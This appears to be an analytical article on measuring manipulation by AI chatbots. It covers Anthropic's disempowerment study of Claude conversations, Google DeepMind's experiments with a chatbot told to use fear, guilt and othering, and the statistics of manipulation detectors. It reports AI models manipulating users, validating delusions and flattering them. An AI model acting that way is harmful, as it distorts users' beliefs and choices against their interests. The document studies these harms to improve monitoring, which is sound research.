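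A small model first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments and actions, each on a scale of none, mild, moderate or severe. Confirming a user's delusion, for example, counts as severe potential for distorted beliefs, even if the user already held the delusion.

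Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In its summary of the research, Anthropic puts severe potential at about 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were far more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each of the three. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and less than 1% of those about software.

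Sharma and colleagues compared the ratings with human labels, and over 95% were within one level of the human label. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of the human label for every conversation that people had labelled none, mild or moderate.

The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real, which they call actualized disempowerment. The signs were users' statements, such as "you've opened my eyes", or "I should have listened to my own intuition" after sending a message that Claude had drafted. Signs of actualized belief distortion appeared in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720) and of actualized action distortion in 0.018% (roughly 270). They found none for value judgments.

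Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low, because people who regret something often don't come back to tell the chatbot. That is plausible, but false positives matter a great deal at rates this small. If the classifier wrongly flagged one conversation in 5,000, those errors would account for 300 of the 720. Classifiers in the study did make mistakes. For example, one meant to find users who treated Claude as their master also picked up many who wanted Claude to call them master.

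User ratings were a poor guide to harm. In a separate sample of over 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, conversations with moderate or severe potential got more approval than average. Approval was below average where there were signs of actualized action or value distortion, which often included expressions of regret. But it was above average where users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. Most of those users still held the belief, so they had no reason to give a thumbs down.

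The signs of regret and action can't validate the potential ratings, because the same model produced both from the same text. The study also looked for signs of actualization only in conversations already rated as having moderate or severe potential. A conversation rated "none" could never count as actualized, even if the user wrote that Claude had harmed her. This procedure guaranteed some association between the two ratings.

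The logs also can't show what users would have done otherwise. Someone who sends a bitter message drafted by Claude might have written a worse one herself. Anthropic notes that users in these conversations were mostly asking for verdicts and scripts rather than being pushed towards them, which makes it even harder to tell what Claude changed. The company says it cannot directly confirm harm from such snapshots. As next steps, it suggests interviews, analysis across several conversations and randomized trials, which would all provide information that isn't in the transcript being rated.

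### The test in EU law

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act combines several of these criteria. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made. This must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Under the European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices, the prohibition applies only if all these conditions are met.

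If a detector correctly flagged the bank's reply, that would be evidence only about the technique. If the woman opened the account because of a false deadline and lost a few pounds in interest, the distortion condition might be met, but the harm condition almost certainly would not be.

Regulators can act when harm is likely, even if no one has been harmed yet. But to use a detector score as evidence of likely harm, they would need to know that high scores are generally associated with harm.

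Experiments can provide only part of the evidence, because researchers can't ethically inflict significant harm on participants. Akbulut and colleagues deliberately measured smaller effects, partly for this reason and partly because small harms to many individuals could add up to a large one for society. Their results are relevant to the legal test, but the experiments didn't test whether effects found with a $3 bonus at stake would also occur with someone's savings at stake.

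### One set of replies, two sets of labels

The choice of reference label can also change which detector looks best. Shin (2026), in *Exposure is not manifestation*, tested two evaluators on the same 720 chatbot replies. Half the replies came from models prompted to show an undesirable trait, such as sycophancy or encouraging dependence, and half came from matched neutral prompts. One evaluator was a small model with 146 million parameters, built to audit behaviour, and the other was a large general-purpose language model acting as a judge.

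Each reply had two labels. The exposure label recorded whether the reply came from a trait-inducing prompt, and the manifestation label recorded whether another AI judge found the trait in the reply. The labels differ because models don't always follow the prompt. Only 61.4% of the replies written under a trait-inducing prompt showed the trait.

Shin scored the evaluators by AUROC, the chance that an evaluator scores a randomly chosen positive reply above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect evaluator gets 1. When the large judge gave a plain yes or no, as such judges usually do, the small auditor scored higher than the judge on exposure (0.804 to 0.718) and lower on manifestation (0.690 to 0.811).

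The reversal depended partly on the format of the answers. The judge had answered yes or no, which produces many ties, while the auditor gave a continuous score. Shin ran the comparison again, with the judge giving its degree of confidence in response to a question written for each label. The judge then scored 0.834 on exposure, too close to the auditor's score to distinguish the two, and 0.958 on manifestation, well above the auditor's. Reducing the auditor's scores to yes or no also removed the reversal. In all three comparisons, however, changing the label from exposure to manifestation shifted the gap between the evaluators by about 0.2 in the judge's favour.

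Shin acknowledges a weakness in the manifestation result. An AI judge supplied the labels, so the large judge's lead may partly come from the similarity between the two models. The lead could be smaller if humans supplied the labels.

The same choice of standard arises for manipulation detectors. In the policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, an AI judge found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot told to use them. If all of that chatbot's replies were labelled manipulative, a detector that agreed perfectly with the judge would appear to miss about 70% of them. Labels based on readers' later choices would be a third standard, and a detector could do well on the other two but badly on that one.

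## Do conversations with more flagged tactics change more beliefs and choices?

Google DeepMind's study, the source of the eight-tactic list, measured what people believed and did after talking with a chatbot, but the researchers counted the chatbot's tactics only in the public-policy experiments. In those experiments, more than tripling the share of flagged replies made no significant difference to people's beliefs. In finance and health, a chatbot told to manipulate did change more beliefs on some measures, but without tactic counts we don't know whether the tactics were responsible.

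### How the experiments worked

The study consisted of nine experiments, one each on public policy, finance and health in each of three countries. Of the 10,101 participants, 3,749 were in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. The chatbot ran on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In each experiment, the researchers randomly divided people into three groups of roughly equal size. One group read the one-sided information cards, one talked with the chatbot given only a persuasive goal (the goal-only chatbot), and one talked with the chatbot also instructed to use the tactics (the tactic-prompted chatbot).

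Each participant in the American policy experiment got one of three questions at random: whether to stop federal funding for public broadcasters, whether people on Medicaid should have to work or study, or whether police should use live facial recognition. People in the card group had to go through six cards, supposedly summaries of opinions found through Google, before they could continue. The researchers barred participants from leaving the browser window so that nobody could look up the fictitious non-profits.

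In finance, the steady fund held large established companies and the risky one invested in newer technology. People could stake their bonus and could also ask to see a financial adviser. In health, they chose between two supplements, one stronger and one gentler. One sleeping tablet, for example, worked within 20 minutes for 90% of users but left 30% of them groggy the next morning. People could pay for a trial from their bonus and could also ask to consult a health adviser.

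A belief counted as "strengthened" only if the person moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the 100-point scale. Someone who began at 60 had to reach 80, so a move from 60 to 75 counted as no change. This measure could therefore miss small shifts in either group, including a small increase in the chatbot's influence from the tactics.

### Three times the tactics, nearly the same result

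An AI judge read every chatbot reply in the policy experiments and found at least one of the eight tactics in 8.8% of the goal-only chatbot's replies and 30.3% of the tactic-prompted chatbot's. The judge makes mistakes, especially on borderline cases, but the tactic-prompted chatbot very likely did use more of the tactics. The most common were appeals to fear, othering and appeals to guilt.

The table shows the results for people. The percentages and intervals are calculated from the study's participant counts, and the last column is the tactic-prompted chatbot's result minus the goal-only chatbot's.

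| Public policy | Cards | Goal-only chatbot | Tactic-prompted chatbot | Difference between chatbots, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 46.8% | 55.1% | 56.2% | 1.1 (−4.2 to 6.4) |
| Switched sides | 31.5% | 45.7% | about 49% | about 3.5 (−2.6 to 9.6) |
| Signed a petition | 33.6% | 38.8% | 40.3% | 1.6 (−2.4 to 5.5) |
| Donated | 12.1% | 14.6% | 14.7% | 0.1 (−2.8 to 2.9) |

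In the first row, the tactic-prompted chatbot strengthened the beliefs of 371 people out of 660, and the goal-only chatbot did so for 377 out of 684. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance from one sample to another, is

√(0.562 × 0.438 ÷ 660 + 0.551 × 0.449 ÷ 684) ≈ 0.027

or 2.7 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 5.3 points on either side of the observed 1.1.

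The extra tactics may still have had an effect. The goal-only chatbot raised the share of people whose beliefs strengthened by about 8 percentage points compared with the cards, and the interval for what the extra tactics added to this runs from -4 to +6 points. With groups of this size, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 7.6 points, even before any correction for multiple tests. Reliably detecting a difference of one point would take about 39,000 people in each group.

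The result is still strong evidence against using the flag rate to measure how much a chatbot persuades. If all of the goal-only chatbot's 8-point advantage over the cards had come from its flagged replies, and the effect grew in proportion to their number, the tactic-prompted chatbot would have had an advantage of about 28 points, because its share of flagged replies was 3.4 times as high. About 75% of its users would then have strengthened their beliefs, but 56% did. For switching sides, the same calculation predicts about 80%, but the actual figure was about 49%. So most of the chatbots' advantage over the cards probably came from something other than the flagged tactics.

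A developer who cut the share of a chatbot's replies that were flagged from 30% to 9% would therefore have little basis for claiming that the chatbot now changes fewer users' minds.

The random assignment makes this comparison much stronger than one between conversations that happened to contain different numbers of tactics. But the comparison tests each chatbot's whole instructions, including the goal-only chatbot's orders not to deceive people. If anything, those orders make the small difference in outcomes more surprising, because the tactic-prompted chatbot had more freedom.

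Participants seemed to notice a difference between the chatbots. On a five-point scale, they rated the tactic-prompted one slightly lower for giving a balanced perspective (3.50 vs. 3.70) and for putting their interests first (3.50 vs. 3.64). They found the two about equally helpful.

The petition result is harder to interpret than the belief results. The paper in one place defines the outcome as signing a petition aligned with the chatbot's goal, but the petition matched each participant's own final opinion. A participant who still opposed facial recognition after a chatbot argued for it would therefore have seen a petition against it. If signing it counted, the measure combines people the chatbot persuaded with people it provoked into acting against its goal. The same problem affects donations.

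### A chatbot told to manipulate did better in health and finance

The two chatbots differed more in the other subjects. The last column below gives the study's own *p*-values, adjusted for the number of comparisons. A value under 0.05 is conventionally called significant.

| Outcome | Cards | Goal-only chatbot | Tactic-prompted chatbot | Difference between chatbots, in points | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
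| Finance: belief strengthened | 16.8% | 41.7% | 49.1% | 7.4 | 0.016 |
| Finance: switched funds | 35.2% | 62.3% | 65.1% | 2.8 | 0.443 |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17.0% | 19.2% | 19.7% | 0.5 | 0.825 |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52.1% | 59.9% | 62.3% | 2.4 | 0.317 |
| Health: belief strengthened | 57.7% | 50.0% | 58.7% | 8.7 | 0.025 |
| Health: switched supplements | 46.3% | 40.7% | 55.1% | 14.4 | below 0.001 |
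| Health: asked for an adviser | 20.4% | 21.1% | 21.4% | 0.3 | 0.994 |
| Health: paid for a trial | 9.7% | 9.9% | 11.0% | 1.1 | 0.722 |

The researchers made twelve comparisons between the two chatbots, including those for the four policy outcomes. Three showed significant differences, all in beliefs. None of the six comparisons of what people did was significant.

The tactic-prompted chatbot came out ahead in all twelve comparisons, though only slightly in some, so "three out of twelve" makes the effect sound more doubtful than it is. Across the three subjects, about 55% of people who talked to the tactic-prompted chatbot either strengthened their belief or switched sides, compared with 49% for the goal-only chatbot. The difference is 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly 3.6 to 8.4. Telling this chatbot to manipulate people therefore made it somewhat better at changing their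 beliefs on average, with most of the gain coming from health and finance.

The study can't show that the tactics work in those subjects, because the AI judge rated only the policy conversations, the subject in which the researchers had checked its accuracy. Without a count of flagged replies in the health conversations, we can't tell whether the 14-point difference in switching between the tactic-prompted and goal-only chatbots accompanied a large increase in tactics or hardly any.

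The instruction also seems to have changed more about the chatbot than its tactics. In health, people rated the tactic-prompted chatbot higher for knowledge (3.32 against 2.78) and helpfulness (3.16 against 2.71), and found it less repetitive. With over a thousand people in each group, differences that large are very unlikely to be due to chance. In finance, the differences in knowledge and helpfulness were about 0.15 points, and in policy they were close to zero. The gap in belief change followed the same order, largest in health and smallest in policy.

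Three subjects are too few to establish a pattern, and people may have rated a chatbot as knowledgeable because it had persuaded them. But the health chatbot quite possibly became more persuasive by being better to talk to. The researchers suspect that built-in safeguards on health topics kept the model close to its instructions and made it dull. Telling it to use a range of persuasive tactics might have given it more to say, including things no detector would flag.

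The health result is also less dramatic when compared with the cards, because the tactic-prompted chatbot strengthened beliefs about as often as they did (58.7% and 57.7%). The chatbots differed significantly because the goal-only one did so badly. In switching, however, the tactic-prompted chatbot beat the cards, which were ordinary one-sided reading material, by nearly 9 points.

Researchers could check a judge's accuracy on health and finance, then run it on the saved conversations about those subjects. This would at least show whether belief change was greater in conversations with more flags.

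### Different tactics, opposite signs

The researchers compared individual policy conversations as well as groups of people. They checked whether people were more likely to change their beliefs or act when a particular tactic had appeared in their chat.

People whose chatbot had appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards its position or act in line with it, but people whose chatbot had used othering or raised doubts about their surroundings were more likely to change their beliefs. These results don't show that the tactics caused the differences, because the chatbot chose when to use each one and may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

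The label for doubt about a person's surroundings covers questioning information from other people or from institutions such as the news media. On the American question about public broadcasters, an ordinary argument that they are politically biased could be flagged under this label. A correlation between the flag and belief change could then partly reflect how convincing people found that argument.

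The opposite signs can cancel out in any detector that reports only one overall score. In a hypothetical set of 300 conversations, the chatbot appeals to guilt in 100, and 40 of those users change their minds. It uses othering in another 100, where 60 users change their minds, and neither tactic in the remaining 100, where 50 do. The rate is 50% in both the flagged and the unflagged conversations, so the overall score has no correlation with belief change, although each tactic does. A detector that reported guilt and othering separately would show both correlations.

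Something like this may have happened in the real data, because fear, guilt and othering were the three most common tactics, and fear and guilt were associated with belief change in the opposite direction from othering. If so, the overall flag rate would predict belief change poorly even if the judge flagged every tactic correctly.

### How large are these correlations?

The researchers used Pearson's *r*, the correlation described earlier. Both quantities here are yes-or-no: a tactic appeared in the conversation or it didn't, and the person changed or didn't. In that case, *r* has a simple relation to the difference in percentages:

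*r* = *d* × √[*q*(1 − *q*) ÷ *p*(1 − *p*)]

where *d* is the difference in the outcome rate between conversations with and without the tactic, *q* is the share of conversations containing the tactic, and *p* is the share of all people with the outcome.

A tactic's correlation with signing the petition could be close to zero even if its effect were as large as that of the whole chatbot. In an invented example, the tactic appears in 20% of conversations and 40% of people sign overall. If people who encountered the tactic were 5 percentage points more likely to sign than those who didn't, then *r* = 0.05 × √(0.16 ÷ 0.24), or about 0.04, which means the tactic and signing share less than 0.2% of their variation. Yet 5 points is about the difference in signing between the goal-only chatbot and the cards.

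Conversely, a statistically significant correlation can be weak. About 2,385 people talked with a chatbot in the policy experiments. If a correlation uses all of those conversations, an *r* of about 0.04 is significant at the usual threshold (*p* < 0.05), and an *r* of 0.07 is significant at *p* < 0.001. A detector's scores could therefore have a highly significant correlation with belief change and still be nearly useless for predicting whether a particular person changed her mind.

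The number of tests is also a problem. Eight tactics and four outcomes make 32 possible pairs. Even if no tactic were related to any outcome, a threshold of 0.05 would produce one or two "significant" results on average. The researchers left out tactics with 150 or fewer observations, which reduces the number of tests, but they did not correct for the number that remained. They describe this part as exploratory, and it should carry less weight than the comparison between the randomly assigned chatbots, where they did adjust for multiple tests.

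The correlations also changed between versions of the paper. An earlier version reported no significant link between the tactics and what people did. The researchers later corrected an error in how they had filtered the data, and the revised version reports that fear and guilt were linked to a lower likelihood of acting in line with the chatbot. The newer results should replace the older ones, but because this link appeared only after the filtering changed, it needs to be confirmed in new data before anyone builds a detector around it.

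In Google DeepMind's public summary, King writes that certain tactics may be more likely to result in harmful outcomes, but that this needs further research. The claim about harm goes a little beyond the data, because the positive correlations are with changed beliefs about public policy, and the study did not measure whether those changes harmed anyone. The summary also omits the negative correlations, which matter at least as much for interpreting a high score.

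According to King, Google DeepMind has released all the materials needed to run the same kind of study with human participants, and the researchers have said they aim to release their data too. With records of individual conversations, others could test whether six mentions of guilt go with more belief change than one. Neither the group comparison nor the published correlations show this directly. The correlations use only whether a tactic appeared at all, so one mention counts the same as six. Running the test separately for each chatbot would keep differences between the two sets of instructions from affecting the result.

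### Can a model predict belief change without counting tactics?

The hidden-incentive experiment described earlier, run by researchers at MIT and Carnegie Mellon University, measured how far each person's belief moved rather than only whether it crossed a threshold, so it is better suited to detecting small effects in individual conversations. Across 1,035 conversations between people and a language model, the manipulative strategies in a conversation did not correlate with how much the person's belief changed.

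So in two studies with different tasks and different ways of measuring belief, the number of tactics was a poor guide to persuasion. Similarly, Sabour and colleagues found no clear increase in harmful choices when they gave their manipulative agent a list of tactics. These results don't rule out a modest effect, but all three would be hard to explain if flagged tactics were the main reason people changed their beliefs and choices.

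The hidden-incentive experiment also tested whether language models could predict directly from a conversation how far the person's belief had moved. The best models' predictions correlated with the actual changes at roughly 0.3 to 0.5, which means the two shared between 9% and 25% of their variation. That is much better than chance but far from enough to judge an individual case.

If those predictions hold up, conversations contain usable information about belief change that the tactic labels miss. That information might be in the quality of the chatbot's arguments, the subject, or the user's messages. For example, "I hadn't thought of that" is a good clue that a user's belief changed, whether or not the chatbot used a listed tactic. A model that relied on such clues could help estimate effects, but it wouldn't necessarily be detecting manipulation, because people also say that after hearing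 a sound argument.

The models also consistently underestimated how far people's beliefs moved. A correlation doesn't reveal this error. If three people's beliefs moved by 10, 20 and 30 points and a model predicted 2, 4 and 6, the correlation would be 1, though every prediction would be a fifth of the true change. Such a model could rank conversations from least to most persuasive, but a company that used its raw predictions to estimate the total effect on users would greatly underestimate that effect. To correct the predictions, the company would need to measure belief changes in at least some real users.

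## Why can a tactic that works show a weak or negative correlation?

In the policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, people were less likely to move towards the chatbot's position if it had appealed to their guilt or fear. These appeals may have had no effect or backfired, but the same correlation could appear even if every appeal made its reader more likely to agree.

### Pressing harder on people who resist

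In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 500 are resistant to a chatbot's position and 500 are open to it. Without a guilt appeal, 20% of the resistant people and 60% of the open ones change their minds. A guilt appeal raises both rates by 10 percentage points. The chatbot uses the appeal mostly in difficult conversations, with 60% of the resistant people and 10% of the open ones.

| Changed their minds | Guilt appeal | No guilt appeal |
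|---|---|---|
| Resistant | 90 of 300 (30%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Open | 35 of 50 (70%) | 270 of 450 (60%) |
| Everyone | 125 of 350 (35.7%) | 310 of 650 (47.7%) |

The appeal works on both resistant and open people, yet overall, the people who received it changed their minds less often, by 12 percentage points. The correlation between receiving the appeal and changing one's mind is about −0.12. This happens because most of the people who received the appeal were resistant to begin with, while most of the others were open. Such a misleading association is called confounding, and it arises when a third factor (here, resistance) influences both the tactic's use and the outcome.

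If the appeal had no effect, 25.7% of the people who received it would have changed their minds, 22 points less than among those who did not. The appeal would have to raise that share by 22 points, more than twice its effect here, to bring the correlation up to zero.

Confounding can also make a tactic look stronger than it is. If the chatbot used the same appeal on 60% of the open people and 10% of the resistant ones, 64.3% of those who received it would change their minds, compared with 32.3% of the rest, so a 10-point effect would look like a 32-point one. The positive correlations for othering and for doubt about a person's surroundings are therefore no easier to interpret than the negative ones.

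The negative correlation in the table is valid for prediction, because people in flagged conversations are less likely to have changed their minds. But the appeal caused 35 of the 350 people who received it to change their minds. A company that searched for affected customers among the unflagged conversations, where more minds changed, would miss all 35.

Psychotherapy researchers call this the responsiveness problem. *The Responsiveness Problem in Psychotherapy* (Kramer and Stiles, 2015) gives the example of therapists who offer clients interpretations of their behaviour. A client with little insight may need to hear an interpretation several times in different words, and may also recover less well. More interpretations would then go with worse outcomes, even if interpretations help. A systematic review, *Effects of the therapist's statements on the patient's outcome*, includes a study in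 which techniques such as challenge and interpretation were more common in cases that ended badly, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.19. These correlations could arise because therapists worked harder with clients who weren't improving, or because the techniques made things worse.

The problem can arise even when everyone is equally resistant. Suppose 1,000 equally persuadable people disagree with a chatbot. Each guilt appeal persuades 20% of those who still disagree, and the chatbot stops when a person agrees or after five appeals. About 590 people receive between one and four appeals, and all of them change their minds. The other 410 receive five, and only 82 of them (20%) change their minds. The number of appeals is negatively correlated with persuasion, even though the appeals caused every change of mind. Controlling for starting opinions wouldn't help, because everyone started with the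 same opinion.

A chatbot's conduct can depend on what the user already thinks. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 616 participants, most of whom talked aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. When told to maintain that it has gone too far, the model engaged with the stated reasons of 91.7% of the users who agreed, but only 24.5% of those who disagreed. When told to maintain the opposite, the figures were 95.0% and 82.7%. The study measured whether the model engaged with people's reasons, so it doesn't show whether a model's use of guilt or fear also depends on the user's views.

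Akbulut and colleagues have data for a more direct test. They also ran their chatbot with simulated users, instructing some to challenge its suggestions and others to accept them. Comparing flag rates between the two groups would show whether the chatbot uses flagged tactics more often when users resist, but the published rates combine the groups.

### Mistakes in the labels

A detector's mistakes can also weaken a correlation. The standard formula for this, called attenuation, is

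*r* observed = *r* true × √(reliability of the detector's score × reliability of the outcome measure)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences rather than random error. It runs from 0 to 1.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, two trained raters scored how manipulative 17 conversations were, with a reliability of 0.61. Assume a detector does equally well. Opinions are easier to measure: in the control group of Frantzi and colleagues, whose members talked to no chatbot, answers before and after correlated at 0.94. A *change* in opinion is another matter, because subtracting one answer from the other removes much of the stable opinion and keeps the errors in both. Suppose each answer has a reliability of 0.94, and the two correlate at 0.85 among people who did talk to a chatbot. If the answers are equally spread out before and after, the reliability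 of the change is only

(0.94 − 0.85) ÷ (1 − 0.85) = 0.60

A true correlation of 0.30 would then appear as 0.30 × √(0.61 × 0.60), or about 0.18.

Random error of this kind pulls a correlation towards zero but can't make it negative. It also can't explain why a strong effect would show almost no correlation. With these reliabilities, an observed correlation of 0.02 would imply a true one of about 0.03.

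Most detectors give yes-or-no flags, which are easier to analyze by counting conversations. Suppose a tactic appears in 200 of 1,000 conversations, and 50% of the people who encounter it change their minds, compared with 40% of the others. The detector flags 60% of the conversations with the tactic (its sensitivity, or recall) and leaves 90% of the rest unflagged (its specificity). It therefore flags 120 conversations that contain the tactic and 80 that don't, and misses the other 80 that contain it.

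- Flagged conversations: 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 40% = 46% changed their minds.
- Unflagged conversations: 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 40% = 41% changed their minds.

The true difference of 10 points appears as 5. In a study of this size, the margin of error is nearly 8 points either way, so researchers would probably detect the difference with correct labels but miss it with this detector's labels.

That calculation assumes the mistakes are unrelated to the outcome. But a detector that reads both sides of a conversation might flag guilt appeals wherever the user sounds annoyed. If its 80 false flags all fall on conversations in which only 10% of people changed their minds, and everything else stays the same, then 34% of people in flagged conversations change their minds, compared with 44% of the others. The detector makes as many mistakes as before, but a 10-point advantage now looks like a 10-point disadvantage.

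### How good was Google DeepMind's judge?

It is hard to tell how much label errors weakened the correlations in the policy experiments, because Akbulut and colleagues tested their AI judge on two rather unusual sets of replies. On the clear examples and counterexamples, which two to five outside experts had labelled, 94.8% of the judge's verdicts were right.

Even a judge this accurate would produce many false flags for a rare tactic. Its accuracy, precision (0.928) and recall (0.938) imply a specificity of about 95%, provided all three figures come from a single pooled set. If a tactic appeared in 3% of replies, the judge would correctly flag about 28 replies in every 1,000 and wrongly flag about 44, so most of its flags for that tactic would be wrong.

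The harder set, called the challenge set, contained up to 100 replies per tactic, all flagged by an earlier version of the judge. Two people labelled each reply. The updated judge had an accuracy of 0.573 and a precision of 0.699 on this set.

Neither figure measures how well the judge performs on ordinary conversations. The challenge set has no obvious negatives, which are the easiest replies to classify and most of what a chatbot writes, so the judge's accuracy in everyday use is probably well above 57%. But the set also excludes every tactic that the earlier judge missed, so it can't show how many the current one misses.

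The same goes for the Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15 between experts and the judge, since alpha tends to be low when nearly all the items are doubtful, as in the challenge set. Using 0.15 as the judge's reliability in the attenuation formula would imply that errors had shrunk every correlation to 39% of its true size or less, which is probably too pessimistic. Because experts agreed with the judge more than with lay raters, the researchers suggest that the judge captured a more stable, if conservative, picture of the tactics, but an alpha of 0.15 is weak evidence for that. Expert labels on a random sample of replies from the experiment itself would be much more useful.

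A study can also miss a tactic's effect when almost every conversation is labelled as using it, because few conversations are left for comparison. Frantzi and colleagues found no association between sycophancy and opinion change, but their AI judge had labelled between 87% and 98% of conversations in each group sycophantic. If the groups were about equal in size, only about 40 of the 452 conversations were labelled non-sycophantic, so a few wrong labels among them could change the result considerably. The estimated association was −0.05 on an 11-point opinion scale, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.54 to 0.44. Talking with the model that maintained that feminism had gone too far shifted opinions by 0.38, and the study might have missed an effect of sycophancy that large. The researchers describe their result as a descriptive association rather than a causal estimate.

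### Adding up different tactics and different amounts

The simplest way to score a conversation is to count its flags. Tactics with opposite effects can cancel out in such a score, as we have seen, but they can also make the same score go with different effects for different chatbots. Suppose each guilt appeal lowers by 5 percentage points the chance that a user changes her mind, and each use of othering raises it by 5. If 80% of a chatbot's flags are for othering and the rest are for guilt, each flag raises the chance by 3 points on average. If the proportions are reversed, each flag lowers it by 3. Even if the detector labelled every message correctly, more flags would go with more persuasion for the first chatbot and less for the second.

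A count also gives the tenth guilt appeal the same weight as the first. For example, three equally large groups of conversations might have zero, one and ten guilt appeals per conversation, with 40%, 50% and 36% of people changing their minds. A single appeal adds 10 percentage points, but a straight line fitted to the counts falls by almost one percentage point per appeal, and the correlation is about −0.08. A researcher who looked only at the correlation would conclude that guilt appeals don't work.

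Overusing a tactic could plausibly make it less persuasive. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a simulation whose artificial listeners are instructed to resist more when the persuader repeats arguments or uses directive language. That rule comes from psychological research, so the simulation isn't independent evidence for it. Studies of fear appeals are less clear. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* notes that some found a straight-line relationship between fear and persuasion, while others found a curved one.

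Flag counts also depend on the length of the conversation. If each reply has an 8.8% chance of a flag, the average for the goal-only chatbot, and the chances are independent, a conversation with five replies has a 37% chance of containing at least one flag. With fifteen replies, the chance is 75%. Someone still arguing after fifteen replies probably differs from someone who stopped at five, perhaps by being more stubborn or more interested, and a raw count mixes that difference with the effect of the tactics. Dividing the count by the number of replies adjusts for length but doesn't account for differences between the people.

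### Persuading some people and repelling others

Suppose 1,000 people receive a guilt appeal. It persuades 150 who would otherwise have refused, but annoys 130 others into refusing when they would have agreed. Agreement rises by only 2 percentage points, so the correlation between the appeal and agreement is close to zero, even though the appeal changed 280 people's answers. If the appeal was for a bad savings account, the 150 people it persuaded are worse off, and the 130 refusals don't help them.

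People respond to manipulative chatbots in different ways. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of an interface for exposing manipulative tactics, sorted 1,927 messages that users wrote to a manipulative AI system. In 40.5% of them, the user carried on without resisting. In the rest, users disputed what the system wrote, objected to being steered, tried to change how it behaved or reacted emotionally. Only 4.6% confronted the manipulation directly.

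Experiments on guilt appeals indicate the likely effect sizes. *When guilt works* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2023) pooled 26 studies (7,512 participants) comparing guilt appeals with emotionally neutral messages. On average, the two groups differed by 0.19 standard deviations (*g* = 0.19, 95% interval 0.10 to 0.28), which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09 if half the participants see the appeal. Even this may overstate the persuasion, because the pooled outcomes include how guilty people felt, along with their attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

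The effects of guilt appeals also varied widely. About 91% of the variation between results was beyond what chance would explain, and the true effects had an estimated standard deviation of 0.49, far larger than their average. If the true effects follow a bell curve, guilt appeals work on average but backfire in about 35% of cases.

Peng and colleagues found that the effect depended on features such as whether the appeal blamed the reader for someone's suffering, whether it recommended a way to make amends, and how close the reader was to the victim. They also report O'Keefe's earlier comparison of five studies, in which more explicit guilt appeals persuaded people less (*r* = −0.26). Explicit appeals are presumably the easiest for a detector to recognise, and a detector that caught them but missed subtler ones would be flagging the less persuasive kind.

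Researchers have disagreed about fear appeals for decades. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, opponents think that frightening people triggers defensive reactions and seldom works, while supporters point to positive effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. *Appeal to fear in health care* summarises three defensive reactions that Janis and Feshbach described in 1953: people stop paying attention, become hostile to whoever is frightening them, or avoid the message by forgetting it or playing down the danger.

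Threatening messages can frighten people, but there is much less evidence on what frightened people then do. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) combined 13 experiments on threatening road-safety messages and found a large effect on fear (*r* = 0.64). *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found no difference in how many people got a tetanus vaccine. A detector could therefore be very good at finding frightening messages without finding the ones that change behaviour.

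### Or the tactic may just not do much

The simplest explanation for a weak correlation is a weak effect, and persuasion research gives it considerable support. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* reviewed 30 meta-analyses of choices such as how severe a threat to depict and whether to state a conclusion outright. It found that the effects of these choices were small and unreliable, even when researchers specified the conditions under which they should matter. Anyone who attributes a weak correlation to one of the other mechanisms should therefore be able to show that mechanism in the data.

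| Possible explanation | What to check | Result if it is right | Result if the tactic does little |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot presses harder on resistant people | Compare people with the same opinions and similar messages *before* the tactic appeared | The difference becomes positive | The difference is near zero |
| Label errors hide the effect | Replace the flags with expert labels on a random sample | The difference grows | It stays near zero |
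| The total hides the effect | Separate the tactics, and the first use from later ones | Some tactics or amounts show clear effects | All of them show little |
| People respond in opposite ways | Compare the spread of belief changes as well as the average | The spread is wider with the tactic | The spread is about the same |

The comparison in the top row only works if researchers measure resistance before the tactic appears. An angry reply to a guilt trip may be an effect of the guilt trip, so comparing only people who replied angrily would remove part of the effect researchers want to measure. The definition of the outcome can also partly control for resistance. A correlation with "flips" in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues compares opponents only with other opponents, but it still groups someone who started at 5 on the 100-point scale with someone who started at 49. Assigning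 the tactic at random would avoid the problem, because users' resistance would no longer affect whether the chatbot used the tactic on them.

Checking the spread requires measuring how far each person moved and in which direction. Suppose belief changes have a standard deviation of 15 points without the tactic, and the tactic moves half of people 10 points towards the chatbot's view and half 10 points away. The average stays the same, but the standard deviation rises to √(15² + 10²), or about 18. Yes-or-no outcomes don't show this, because 150 people persuaded and 130 repelled give the same totals as 20 persuaded and nobody repelled.

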